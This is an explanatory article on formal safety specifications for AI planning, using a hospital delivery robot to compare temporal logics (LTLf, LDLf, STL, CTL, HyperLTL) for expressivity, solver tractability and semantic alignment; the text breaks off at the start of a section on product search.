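# Expressivity, solver tractability and semantic alignment in formal safety specifications for AI planning

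## What is a formal safety specification, and what three things are asked of it?

In AI planning, a program works out, before acting, a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. Reaching the goal is often not enough, because the plan must also be safe. For example, a robot delivering medicine to a hospital bed should not go through a room full of infectious patients. The people responsible therefore add safety rules in ordinary language. A *formal safety specification* is one or more formulas, with exact semantics, intended to capture those rules. Because the semantics are exact, a program can check whether a plan complies, and a planner can discard non-compliant plans while it searches.

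Control engineers routinely write such specifications, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) points out, but writing them gets harder as systems move into general, open-ended settings. The paper ranks approaches by how much safety they would give if they succeeded. Level 0 has no specification. At level 3, people write specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally, and at level 6 they do so for comprehensive properties that take substantial effort. A delivery robot with a few rules about rooms and hygiene is at about level 3, where a lot can still go wrong.

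### Planning problems, plans and traces

A planning problem starts from *fluents*, which are statements whose truth can change, such as "the robot is holding medicine". A *state* fixes the truth value of every fluent, so thirty fluents allow more than a billion states. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the fluents it makes true or false. The problem also includes an initial state and a goal. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

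*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti, 2022) defines a planning problem as a triple ⟨D, s₀, φ⟩, where D is the domain with its fluents and actions, s₀ is the initial state, and φ is a goal formula. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is executed. Executing the plan takes the system through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, called a *trace*. The plan solves the problem if its trace satisfies φ.

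In classical planning, φ describes only the last state, such as the medicine being in ward 3. Safety rules mostly concern what happens on the way, so they need a φ that can describe the whole trace. De Giacomo and his co-authors use formulas that refer to earlier states in the trace, but the definition works equally well for formulas that refer to later ones. Classical planning also assumes that every action has exactly one outcome. If an action can have more than one, as when a door may or may not open, a fixed sequence of actions is no longer enough, and the solution becomes a strategy that chooses each action based on the trace so far.

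A *solver* is the program that searches for the plan. De Giacomo and colleagues used one called Fast Downward in their experiments. A solver can find a plan, prove that no plan exists, or run out of time or memory before reaching an answer. Someone waiting for a delivery sees the same result in the last two cases, but a faster computer helps only when the solver ran out of time or memory.

### A hospital robot with five rules

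Suppose a hospital buys a robot that carries medicine to the wards and takes waste away. The staff give it five safety rules:

1. Never enter the isolation room.
2. After handling waste, handle no medicine until disinfected.
3. Deliver within 10 minutes of a request.
4. Stay at least 1 metre from people.
5. Always remain able to return to the dock.

A new nurse would understand all five rules without explanation, but each requires something different from a formal language. The isolation rule concerns each state separately, and the disinfection rule concerns the order of events. The delivery rule needs a clock, and the distance rule needs a measured quantity rather than a true-or-false fact. Unlike the other four, the return rule concerns what the robot *could* do at each moment, whether or not it ever does it.

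### Linear temporal logic

The isolation and disinfection rules can easily be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. LTL adds operators about time to "and", "or", "not" and "implies". It was originally defined over infinite traces, which suit systems that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. A delivery ends, so planners tend to use LTLf, which interprets the same formulas over finite traces. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) gives the exact clauses for next, until, eventually and always. The clause for weak until follows the equivalence in Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, an online catalogue of reusable temporal formulas.

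| Operator | Written | True at instant i of a finite trace exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| next | `X p` | i is not the last instant, and p holds at i+1 |
| eventually | `F p` | p holds at some instant from i to the last, both included |
| always | `G p` | p holds at every instant from i to the last |
| until | `p U q` | q holds at some instant j, no earlier than i, and p holds at every instant from i up to but not including j |
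| weak until | `p W q` | `p U q` is true at i, or p holds at every instant from i to the last |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at instant 0.

Unlike `p U q`, which requires q to happen at some point, `p W q` allows q never to happen, provided p holds to the end. This is the only difference between the two kinds of until, and it matters a great deal in safety work.

Finite traces also change the meaning of some familiar formulas. At the last instant, `X p` is false whatever p is, because there is no next instant. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that `G F p`, "always eventually p", means that p keeps recurring forever on an infinite trace, but only that p holds in the last state on a finite one. An engineer who writes "always eventually at the dock" to make a robot return regularly gets a robot that has to finish at the dock but may stay away until then.

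### Two of the rules as formulas

Let `isolation` be true when the robot is in the isolation room, `waste` when it is handling waste, `medicine` when it is handling medicine, and `disinfected` when it is clean. The isolation rule becomes

`G ¬isolation`

and the disinfection rule becomes

`G (waste → (¬medicine W disinfected))`.

The formula requires that whenever the robot handles waste, it handles no medicine from that instant until it has been disinfected. If it is never disinfected, it handles no medicine for the rest of the trace. A trace without any waste satisfies the formula trivially, as it should.

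Both formulas follow standard patterns. Specification Patterns lists the form of the isolation rule as "absence, globally". Its entry for "absence, after Q until R" is `G ((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R))`. Substituting waste for Q, disinfection for R and medicine for P gives a formula equivalent to the disinfection formula. The extra `¬R` makes no difference, because a weak until is already true at any instant where its second part holds.

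Here is a trace that complies, with the movements between rooms left out:

| Instant | Action just taken | waste | medicine | disinfected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | no | no | yes |
| 1 | pick up waste | yes | no | no |
| 2 | drop waste | no | no | no |
| 3 | disinfect | no | no | yes |
| 4 | pick up medicine | no | yes | yes |

The obligation arises at instant 1 and ends at instant 3. If the robot swaps its last two actions, it holds medicine at instant 3 while still contaminated, and the trace violates the formula even if the robot disinfects afterwards.

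A safety specification can also be written without temporal logic. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a number d to the planning problem to count the dangers a plan triggers. Each dangerous action increases d by a given amount if its condition holds, and the goal requires the final total to be at or below a threshold. The paper sets both the initial count and the threshold to zero, so a single triggered danger makes the plan unsafe. To encode the isolation rule, entering the room adds one to d. The disinfection rule also needs a fluent that records whether the robot has touched waste since its last disinfection, because this scheme has no weak until operator to express that history.

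### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists use "safety" in a narrower sense than hospitals do. In Leslie Lamport's informal distinction, a safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's exact definitions. A property is a *safety property* if every violating trace has a finite beginning that no continuation can make comply. It is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning can be continued into a trace that complies. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

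The disinfection rule, for example, is a safety property when written with weak until, because once the robot touches medicine too early, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Written with until instead, the formula combines the original rule with a second requirement, `G (waste → F disinfected)`, which means "whenever the robot handles waste, it is disinfected then or later". Over infinite traces this second requirement is a liveness property, because however long the robot has put off disinfection, it could still be disinfected. The staff never asked for this requirement. If the robot's last job of the day is a waste run and the washing station has closed, the formula with until rules out a plan that complies with all of the staff's rules.

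The delivery rule requires something good to happen, as liveness properties do, but its deadline makes it a safety property. Once ten minutes have passed without a delivery, nothing that happens later can satisfy the rule. If it only required delivery eventually, it would be a liveness property. A rule that matters for patients' safety can therefore belong to either class, and the class doesn't indicate how much harm a violation does.

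The distinction between safety and liveness needs care on finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi put "liveness" in quotation marks when they apply it to `F p`, because the mathematical class consists of properties that no finite run can settle, and a finite trace does settle `F p` when it ends. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) describes recovering safety properties in LTLf by requiring that every non-empty beginning of the trace satisfy the formula, as well as the whole trace. It cites a 2021 theorem that LTLf, read in this way, can express every safety property that LTL can. The isolation and disinfection formulas pass this stricter test whenever they pass the ordinary one, because every non-empty beginning of a compliant trace also complies. The version with until can pass the ordinary test and fail the stricter one, because a trace cut between the waste and the disinfection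 leaves an obligation unmet.

### Expressivity, tractability and semantic alignment

A useful specification must meet three requirements. Its language must be expressive enough to state the rule, where *expressivity* is the range of distinctions the language can draw between behaviours. A solver must be able to produce an answer within acceptable time and memory (*tractability*). The formula must allow the behaviours its author meant to allow, and no others (*semantic alignment*).

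The return rule exceeds LTL's expressivity because LTL describes single traces, and a trace records where the robot went but not where it could have gone. De Giacomo and Vardi make the same point about preconditions, noting that a linear-time formula can require that an action's precondition held whenever the action occurred, but cannot express that the action was *possible*. Logics that describe branching futures can state the return rule, but an engineer who has only LTL must write a substitute. "Finish at the dock" rules out a robot that ends its shift in ward 5 with a full battery and a clear corridor. "Keep the battery above 20 per cent" forbids a robot at 15 per cent beside the dock, yet allows one at 60 per cent behind a locked fire door. The engineer could also add a fluent `can-return` and require that it always hold. The formula is then trivial, but somebody has to compute the value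 of `can-return` for every state, which moves the original problem into the domain description.

Tractability can become a problem if the robot has twenty compartments and the disinfection rule applies to each one separately. The specification is then twenty copies of one short formula, which is easy to write and read. But the planner must track which compartments are contaminated, and twenty compartments, each clean or dirty, allow 1,048,576 combinations for every position and load of the robot. A good solver will not visit them all and may find a plan quickly. But if it takes fifteen minutes to plan a delivery due in ten, the specification has failed in practice, however well it matches what the staff wanted.

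Semantic alignment can fail for the disinfection formula above even if the formula itself is correct. Suppose the engineer who models the "pick up waste" action forgets to specify that the robot is no longer disinfected afterward. The robot starts its shift clean, so `disinfected` stays true in the model all day, and the weak until is satisfied as soon as the robot picks up waste. The solver can then return a three-action plan (pick up waste, drop waste, pick up medicine) that omits the disinfection step in the safe four-action plan. A planner that selects for short plans will choose the unsafe plan, and a checker that uses the same domain description will certify it.

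*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of specification and verification methods for agents built on language models, concludes that verifying a PDDL model with wrong preconditions or effects gives false assurance. Specifications are hard to get right, according to the survey, because people state what they need in ordinary language, while every formal specification language takes expertise to use correctly. Language models can lower this barrier by translating ordinary language into formal specifications, but the survey found no system that turns ambiguous requirements into verified, complete specifications across open-ended tasks.

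### The claim that the three demands trade off

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, June 2026) surveys safety in robots that handle objects over many steps. For systems that translate spoken or written restrictions into something a planner can use, it identifies the critical open gap as an "inherent trade-off between logical expressivity, solver tractability, and semantic alignment". The survey describes two ways the translation can fail. In *over-constraint*, several qualitative safety rules become rigid formulas that exclude one another, so the solver finds no solution. In *under-constraint*, the translation misses something that the person who gave the restriction took for granted, so the planner satisfies the formula but violates the intent behind it.

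Both problems can occur with the hospital robot. Suppose a delivery counts as complete when a nurse takes the medicine from the tray. The nurse has to come within a metre of the robot to do that, so no plan can satisfy both the distance rule and the delivery rule as written. The staff who wrote "stay at least 1 metre from people" didn't mean it to apply to handovers, but they didn't think to state the exception. The specification also omits the fact that picking up waste contaminates the robot. This is a case of under-constraint, because the contaminated robot still satisfies every written rule.

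Both terms are more useful in a slightly wider sense than the survey gives them. Let I be the set of traces the author means to allow and A the set the formula allows, given the domain description. A specification over-constrains if some trace in I is not in A, even if many other plans remain. It under-constrains if some trace in A is not in I. A specification can do both, as the battery rule does. Alignment means that I and A are equal.

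Kim and colleagues give no citation, proof or measurement for their claim that the trade-off is inherent. Their survey sorts evidence about safety into formal (a theorem or certificate), statistical (a bounded probability) and empirical (observed behaviour in tests), and they offer none of these for the claim. It is the informed judgement of people who have read widely in the field, and the examples above make it plausible. But "inherent" is a strong word, and at least one of the links does not hold in general.

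That link is between expressivity and tractability. De Giacomo and Vardi extend LTLf to a strictly more expressive logic, and the basic reasoning problems stay in the same complexity class. The survey cites the worst-case difficulty of reasoning in LTL as a drawback of temporal specifications. But De Giacomo and colleagues recall that planning for an ordinary final-state goal is already in that class when every action has a single outcome, so the citation does not show that temporal rules make such planning harder in the worst case. When outcomes are uncertain, the worst-case difficulty does differ between the two kinds of goal. Whether a more expressive language is slower to plan with therefore depends on the language and the planning problem.

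A more expressive language may improve or worsen alignment. It spares the author a substitute such as the battery rule, but it also offers more ways to write a subtly wrong formula. Only studies of people and language models writing formulas can show which effect is larger, and the survey reports no such comparison. The kind of over-constraint the survey describes can occur even when the problem is tractable. A solver might prove within a second that the distance rule and the handover are incompatible, but the medicine would still be undelivered.

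## What can each specification language say about safety?

Some safety rules need very little expressive power, and others need more than LTL provides. Language B is at least as expressive as language A if every formula of A has a counterpart in B that is true of exactly the same behaviours. The hospital robot's five rules, with a few additions, need several different languages.

### Forbidden states and preconditions

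A planner can enforce the isolation rule without temporal logic. The engineer either deletes every state in which the robot is in the isolation room, or gives the `move` action a precondition that rules out that destination. Preconditions can also forbid an act in a harmless place, such as opening the waste hatch in a ward. De Giacomo and Vardi write a precondition in LTLf as `G (X a → p)`, where `a` is true just after the action happens, so `p` must hold now if the action comes next. They also encode effects and the facts that an action leaves unchanged, which turns a whole classical planning problem into one LTLf formula. A plan exists exactly when some trace satisfies that formula.

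Neither device can refer to past states. Suppose disinfection wears off after an hour even if the robot touches nothing. A robot that has just carried waste and one that has stood idle for hours can then be in the same state, with an empty tray and `disinfected` false. The disinfection rule keeps only the first robot away from medicine, but a precondition must either allow both or block both. The engineer has to add a fluent that records contact with waste, or use a language with operators for the order of events.

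### Order: LTL and LTLf

Most rules with the words "before", "after" or "until" fit into LTL and LTLf. Here are some more the hospital might want, where `collect`, `disinfect` and `enter` are true at the instant of the corresponding action:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Carry no medicine before a pharmacist signs | `¬medicine W signed` |
| Disinfect after each waste collection and before the next one | `G (collect → X (¬collect U disinfect))` |
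| Enter the operating wing at most once | `¬F (enter ∧ X F enter)` |

The `X` in the last formula is easy to leave out, but without it the formula would forbid the robot from entering at all. "Eventually" includes the present instant, so a single entry would count as two.

LTLf has the same expressive power as first-order logic over the instants of a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi recall. This first-order logic can use "there is an instant", "for every instant" and "earlier than". The previous section's definition of `p U q`, for example, translates directly into it. Conversely, every first-order statement about the order of events has an equivalent LTLf formula.

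### The same formula on finite and infinite traces

The previous section showed that "always eventually at the dock" shrinks to "at the dock at the end" on a finite trace. Other formulas lose all their solutions. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to patrol between the dock (`a`) and the wards (`b`), and writes

`F a ∧ G (a → F b) ∧ G (b → F a) ∧ G ¬(a ∧ b)`.

On an infinite trace, a robot that goes back and forth between the two places forever satisfies the formula. No finite trace satisfies it, because every visit to one place requires a later visit to the other, and the last visit has none after it. A planner that uses LTLf will correctly report that no plan exists, and the engineer may mistakenly look for an error in the map.

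De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali give the formula in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, along with a test for when the difference is harmless. They extend the finite trace into an infinite one by adding an `end` event that repeats forever, with every other proposition false. A formula is *insensitive to infiniteness* if it has the same truth value on every finite trace as on that trace's extension. An ordinary LTL reasoner can check this automatically. The researchers ran the check on 18 standard patterns from Declare, a language for describing business processes, and 17 passed.

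The pattern that failed forbids two tasks from following each other directly. Its published formula uses `X`, which on a finite trace requires a next instant to exist, so the formula also forbids the first task from ending the trace. None of the informal descriptions of the pattern included this restriction. The robot could have the same problem with `G (waste → X ¬medicine)`, which rules out any plan that ends with a waste run. Replacing `X` with *weak next* fixes this, because weak next is true at the last instant regardless of the formula it applies to.

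The test can also give different results for two ways of writing the isolation rule. `G ¬isolation` passes, because `isolation` is false throughout the added part. If the engineer instead uses a fluent `outside`, true whenever the robot is outside the isolation room, `G outside` is false on every extended trace, because `outside` is also false in the added part. Repeating the last state forever would avoid this, and De Giacomo and colleagues regard that extension as suitable when propositions describe the state of the domain, as fluents do. Their own extension fits propositions that stand for actions. The engineer therefore has to know which extension a tool uses before reusing a formula from the infinite setting. *Linear-Time Temporal Answer Set Programming* (Aguado, Cabalar and colleagues, 2020) points out that operators that refer to the past avoid the problem, because the end of a trace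 affects only operators that refer to the future.

### Counting: LDLf

Suppose the maintenance staff add a rule that the robot must test its brakes at every even-numbered step, and may also test them at other steps. This looks no harder than the disinfection rule, but no LTL formula over `brake` alone can state it. A tempting attempt is

`brake ∧ G (brake → X ¬brake) ∧ G (¬brake → X brake)`.

It requires the robot to alternate, so it excludes a robot that tests its brakes at every step, even though that robot follows the rule.

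Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that every other attempt fails too. Consider infinite traces in which the robot tests its brakes at the first i instants, skips one test, and then tests at every instant after that. A formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on all such traces with i greater than n. A formula with three "next" operators therefore cannot distinguish a robot that skips the test at instant 4 from one that skips it at instant 5, although only the first robot breaks the rule, and adding more "next" operators only moves the problem to a later pair of instants.

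The proof goes by induction on the structure of the formula:

- `brake` by itself is true at instant 0 on all these traces.
- "And", "or" and "not" cannot separate two traces that their parts do not separate.
- `X f` on the trace with i initial tests has the same value as `f` on the trace with i−1. Since `f` has one "next" fewer, the induction hypothesis still applies.
- `G f` requires `f` on the traces with i, i−1, …, n+1 initial tests, where its value is the same by hypothesis, and then requires `G f` on the trace with n, which doesn't depend on i. The argument for "until" is similar.

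The same reasoning rules out "every third step" and every longer interval.

A regular expression has no difficulty here, because "a brake test, then anything, repeated" is a regular expression. But De Giacomo and Vardi regard regular expressions as too low-level for writing specifications, since they have no direct way to write "not" or "and". They therefore combine the two in *linear dynamic logic on finite traces* (LDLf), with this grammar:

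`φ ::= A | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨ρ⟩φ`

`ρ ::= ψ | φ? | ρ + ρ | ρ ; ρ | ρ*`

Here A is a proposition and ρ describes a stretch of the trace. The simplest stretch is one step from an instant where ψ, a formula without temporal operators, holds. The symbol `+` means a choice, `;` means one stretch after another, `*` means any number of repetitions including none, and `φ?` checks φ without moving forward. The formula `⟨ρ⟩φ` is true at instant i if some instant j has φ true and the stretch from i to j matches ρ. Its counterpart `[ρ]φ` requires φ at every such j. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2019) describes the two operators, in the version for infinite traces, as guarded forms of "eventually" and "always". The brake rule becomes

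`[(true ; true)*] brake`,

which requires a brake test at every instant that lies an even number of steps from the start.

LDLf can express every property of finite traces that a finite automaton can recognise, whereas LTLf can express only some of them. LTLf's operators are still available in LDLf, since `X p` is `⟨true⟩p` and, for a proposition p, `p U q` is `⟨p*⟩q`. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) calls LDLf as natural as LTLf, though hospital staff would probably find the brake formula harder to check than the isolation formula. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2025) replaces LDLf's regular expressions with automata and gets the same expressive power.

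An engineer restricted to LTL can still express the brake rule by adding a fluent `even` to the domain. The fluent is true at the start, every action flips it, and the rule becomes `G (even → brake)`. Wolper gives a version of this trick that quantifies over an extra alternating proposition. His theorem limits what LTL can state with a fixed set of propositions, but a planner's author can often add one. The `even` fluent is trivial to keep up to date, unlike the `can-return` fluent of the previous section.

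### Clocks and distances: metric logics and STL

LTL counts steps and ignores how long they take. If every step lasts one minute, an engineer can write the ten-minute deadline with nested "next" operators, but a drive to ward 5 and the opening of a tray are both single actions in most planning domains. *Metric temporal logic*, which *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness* (2014) credits to Koymans, attaches a time interval to each operator. The delivery rule becomes

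`G (request → F_[0,10] delivered)`.

The formula's time limits are clear only if their units are stated. The 2014 paper measures intervals in samples, so the deadline would be five minutes for a robot that records its position every 30 seconds.

Metric logics also have limits on what they can express. Hirshfeld and Rabinovich (2007), in *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time*, studied "counting modalities", which state that something happens at least n times within the next unit of time. They proved that the modality for each n cannot be expressed using those for smaller n, and that no temporal logic with finitely many operators can express them all over the real line. A hospital that wants to limit how often a fire door opens in any ten minutes may therefore need an operator that its metric logic lacks.

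*Signal temporal logic* (STL) also allows measured quantities. Its basic statements are inequalities such as `d ≥ 1`, where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres. The distance rule for a shift of length T is `G_[0,T] (d ≥ 1)`. Besides a true-or-false reading, STL has a numerical one, the *robustness score*, which measures how comfortably a signal satisfies a formula or how badly it violates it. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, give the standard definition for a signal recorded at a finite number of times:

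| Formula | Score at sample i |
|---|---|
| `x ≥ c` | the value of x at i, minus c |
| `¬(x ≥ c)` | c minus the value of x at i |
| `φ ∧ ψ` | the smaller of the two scores |
| `φ ∨ ψ` | the larger of the two scores |
| `G_I φ` | the lowest score of φ among the samples in the interval |
| `F_I φ` | the highest score of φ among the samples in the interval |
| `φ U_I ψ` | for each sample j in the interval, the smaller of ψ's score at j and φ's lowest score from i up to but not including j; then the highest of these results |

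A positive score means that the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score means that it violates it, while zero is inconclusive. Suppose a nurse walks past the robot:

| Time (seconds) | Distance d (metres) | Score of `d ≥ 1` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The score of `G_[0,6] (d ≥ 1)` is the lowest number in the last column, 0.2, so the robot complied with 20 centimetres to spare. If the third distance were 0.7 metres, the score would be −0.3. Unlike a true or false result, these numbers let a test generator move towards scenarios with lower and lower scores until it finds a violation.

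*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) restates a theorem that the score never overstates how far a signal can change before the verdict changes. With a score of 0.2, sensor errors below 20 centimetres cannot turn compliance into violation. But the score can understate this margin. The formula `d ≥ 1 ∨ ¬(d ≥ 1)` is true of every signal, yet it scores only 0.2 at a distance of 1.2 metres.

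The score omits information that can matter more for safety. It covers only the recorded samples, and the nurse may have come closest between them, at second 3. If a sensor fails for the whole interval of a `G_I` formula, there are no samples to score, and the minimum of an empty set is plus infinity, so the robot gets the best possible score. The score also measures margins in value rather than in time. Two robots that stop equally close to the bed can get the same score for a ten-minute deadline even if one took three minutes and the other nine and a half. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses *time robustness*, which measures the margin in time. When a specification combines distance with battery charge, taking the smaller score compares metres with percentages, so somebody has to choose the scales.

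Papers can define even a familiar operator differently. For example, `locked U nurse` is meant to keep the medicine tray locked until a nurse arrives. Koll and colleagues' definition allows the tray to be already open at the instant she arrives. *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines STL's "until" so that the tray must still be locked at that instant. Wolper's U is the weak until, so the formula also holds if the nurse never arrives and the tray stays locked.

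### Possibility: CTL and the return rule

None of these additions helps with "always remain able to return to the dock", because LTL, LDLf and STL formulas all describe one trace at a time. *Computation tree logic* (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures. Each of its temporal operators comes paired with A, "on all paths", or E, "on at least one path". The return rule is

`AG EF dock`,

which means that on all paths, at every point, some path leads to the dock.

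LTL cannot express the return rule. Suppose a hospital robot in ward 5 can either stay there or take the lift down to the dock, so the return rule holds. An LTL formula equivalent to the rule would have to be true of every possible trace, including the one where the robot stays in ward 5 forever. If the lift breaks down, that trace is the only one left, so the formula is still true, but the return rule is now false because the robot can't reach the dock.

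The meaning of a formula such as `AG EF dock` depends on the tree of executions over which it is evaluated. In *The Planning Spectrum*, Pistore and Vardi (2007) study planning goals in which every partial execution of a plan must be extendable to one that succeeds. This allows trial-and-error plans such as "try to pick up the object until it works". They evaluate these goals over the executions of the plan itself. If every action has one outcome, a plan has only one execution, and `AG EF dock` requires the plan to keep going back to the dock. The staff meant the weaker requirement that the robot *could* go back if it had to. To capture this, the solver must evaluate `EF dock` over all the actions available in the hospital, including those the plan never uses.

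When outcomes are uncertain, E covers lucky outcomes as well as the robot's choices. If the fire door opens on some attempts and jams on others, `EF dock` is true as long as one possible outcome lets the robot through. A cautious hospital would want the robot to have a strategy that gets it to the dock whatever the door does. Alternating-time temporal logic, which contains CTL, can express that requirement. Pistore and Vardi find further levels between "some execution succeeds" and "every execution succeeds". They let a hostile and a friendly player take turns choosing the outcomes, in any pattern of alternation, and prove that this gives only eight distinct levels. If the goal is just to reach a place, only three are distinct.

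Although CTL can express the return rule and LTL cannot, LTL can express some properties that are beyond CTL. One is `F G dock`, which means, over infinite traces, that from some point on the robot stays at the dock for good. Suppose a docked robot may leave for at most one last errand, after which it docks permanently. Every possible trace satisfies `F G dock`, including the one where the robot never leaves. The obvious CTL version, `AF AG dock`, is false because a robot that keeps waiting at the dock could still leave at any moment, so it never reaches a point from which all futures stay docked. No other CTL formula is equivalent to `F G dock` either. Graf (1984) proved a similar result for a linear-time logic and a branching-time logic that Lamport had already compared, showing that each has a formula with no equivalent in the other.

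These languages are therefore only *partially ordered* by expressivity. LDLf is more expressive than LTLf, and CTL\*, which lets path quantifiers and temporal operators mix freely, is more expressive than both LTL and CTL. But LTL and CTL are incomparable, meaning each can express properties the other can't. CTL and STL are also incomparable, since CTL has no distances and STL has no alternative futures. A hospital that wants all five rules needs either a combined language or several specifications used together. A richer language makes the solver's work harder only in some cases, which the next section examines.

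### What the battery substitute gets wrong

Suppose the hospital's solver accepts only formulas about single traces, and the engineer falls back on the battery rule from the previous section, now with a threshold of 30 per cent: `G (battery > 30)`. Moving from one room to the next costs 5 per cent. In the first trace the robot enters a storeroom whose door locks behind it:

| Instant | Place | Battery | Above 30? | Can return? |
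|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dock | 90 | yes | yes |
| 1 | corridor | 85 | yes | yes |
| 2 | storeroom | 80 | yes | no |
| 3 | storeroom | 80 | yes | no |

The substitute allows this trace, and the robot stays in the storeroom until somebody finds it. In the second trace the robot drives home from ward 5:

| Instant | Place | Battery | Above 30? | Can return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ward 5 | 38 | yes | yes |
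| 1 | corridor | 33 | yes | yes |
| 2 | lobby | 28 | no | yes |
| 3 | dock | 23 | no | yes |

The substitute forbids this trace even though the robot does exactly what the return rule is there to protect.

A different threshold would not help, because any threshold high enough to exclude the first trace (above 80 per cent) would also exclude the second. A numerical score would not reveal the mistake either. The first trace never drops below 80, so its robustness score is 50, while the second drops to 23 and scores −7. A planner that selects for high scores would choose the first trace, in which the robot is trapped, because the score measures the distance from violating a formula that specifies the wrong property.

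### Rules about every object

The distance rule applies to every person, and the disinfection rule may apply to every compartment. Quantifiers over objects state this directly:

`∀c G (waste(c) → (¬medicine(c) W disinfected(c)))`.

Quantifying over compartments adds to the syntax of LTLf, because the first-order logic behind LTLf quantifies only over instants. It adds no expressive power for twenty known compartments, since the engineer can write the formula out twenty times. The same expansion doesn't work for people, because they come and go. If the engineer expands the distance rule into one formula for each member of staff on the rota, none of the formulas limits how close the robot may drive to a visitor.

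The order of the symbols also matters. `G ∃n oncall(n)` requires that at every moment some nurse is on call for the robot. `∃n G oncall(n)` requires the same nurse to be on call for the whole trace, which a hospital would not want.

### Rules that compare traces: HyperLTL

Now suppose the hospital adds a privacy rule that the robot's route must not reveal which drug a patient is getting. Insulin is in the cold store and painkillers are at the front counter, so anyone who watches the robot can tell which it is fetching. The route reveals the drug only because the robot would have taken a different route for another drug.

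*A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains that earlier temporal logics, both linear and branching, refer to only one path at a time and so cannot relate several. LTL, for example, cannot express the privacy rule. A robot that only ever fetches insulin, always through the cold store, complies with the rule, and so does a robot that only ever fetches painkillers from the front counter. If an LTL formula accepts both robots, then each of their traces satisfies it, so it must also accept a robot with both kinds of trace, even though that robot breaks the rule.

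HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) proposes, puts quantifiers over traces in front of an LTL formula. Let `order` be the public part of a request (the bed and the time, without the drug) and `place` the robot's position. The privacy rule becomes

`∀π ∀π′. G (order_π = order_π′) → G (place_π = place_π′)`.

For any two traces with the same public orders, the robot must be in the same places at the same times. Security researchers call this kind of rule *observational determinism*. A planner cannot establish it by examining one plan, because the rule constrains how the plans for different drugs relate.

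Under this rule, the hospital's robot has to visit both the cold store and the front counter on every run, or someone has to move the drugs. A weaker rule, *generalized noninterference*, lets the robot vary its route as long as the drug doesn't affect which routes are possible. Expressing it in HyperLTL requires an existential quantifier, because for any two traces with the same public orders, there must be a third with the same orders, the first trace's drug and the second trace's route. A robot can satisfy this rule by sometimes visiting the front counter first and sometimes the cold store first, whichever drug it is fetching.

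*A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) points out that observational determinism still holds after *refinement*, which means removing some of the behaviours a system allows. Generalized noninterference, the weaker rule, may stop holding. For example, if a software update makes the robot always start with the cold store when it fetches insulin, the third trace disappears and the route reveals the drug.

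HyperLTL also does not account for how often things happen. Suppose the robot starts with the cold store on 99 of every 100 insulin runs and on 1 of every 100 painkiller runs. Both routes remain possible for both drugs, so generalized noninterference can hold. But if the two drugs are equally common, someone who sees the robot go to the cold store first can be 99 per cent sure it is fetching insulin.

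## Why do richer specifications make planning harder?

To enforce a rule about the whole trace, a planner needs a record of what has happened so far. For example, before the robot picks up medicine, the planner must track whether the robot has handled waste since its last disinfection. The solver must then distinguish situations that it could otherwise treat as the same. The number of these situations can be very large, and it depends partly on the specification language and partly on whether the robot's actions always turn out as planned.

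### From a formula to a monitor

The planner can keep its record in a *monitor*, a finite automaton that reads the trace one state at a time. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, build such automata by working out, after each instant, which parts of the formula the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For the disinfection rule, two facts about the operators are enough:

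- `G f` requires `f` now and `G f` again from the next instant.
- `p W q` requires nothing more if `q` holds now. Otherwise `p` must hold now, and `p W q` carries over to the next instant.

At the start, the only obligation is the formula itself, `G (waste → (¬medicine W disinfected))`. If the robot handles waste and is not disinfected at that instant, `¬medicine W disinfected` carries over as well. No other combination can arise, so the monitor has two live states, `clear` and `contaminated`, plus a `violated` state that it never leaves. It starts in `clear` and moves as follows when it reads the next instant of the trace:

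| Monitor state | Disinfected | Not disinfected, with medicine | Not disinfected, no medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | violated if `waste` holds, otherwise clear | contaminated if `waste` holds, otherwise clear |
| contaminated | clear | violated | contaminated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

On the five-instant trace in the first section (start, pick up waste, drop waste, disinfect, pick up medicine), the monitor goes through clear, contaminated, contaminated, clear and clear. If the robot swaps the last two actions, the monitor reaches `violated` at instant 3 and stays there.

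A trace complies if the monitor ends in either live state. Replacing weak until with until would leave the table unchanged, but a trace would comply only if the monitor ended in `clear`. The stricter formula therefore needs no extra monitor states.

### Searching the product

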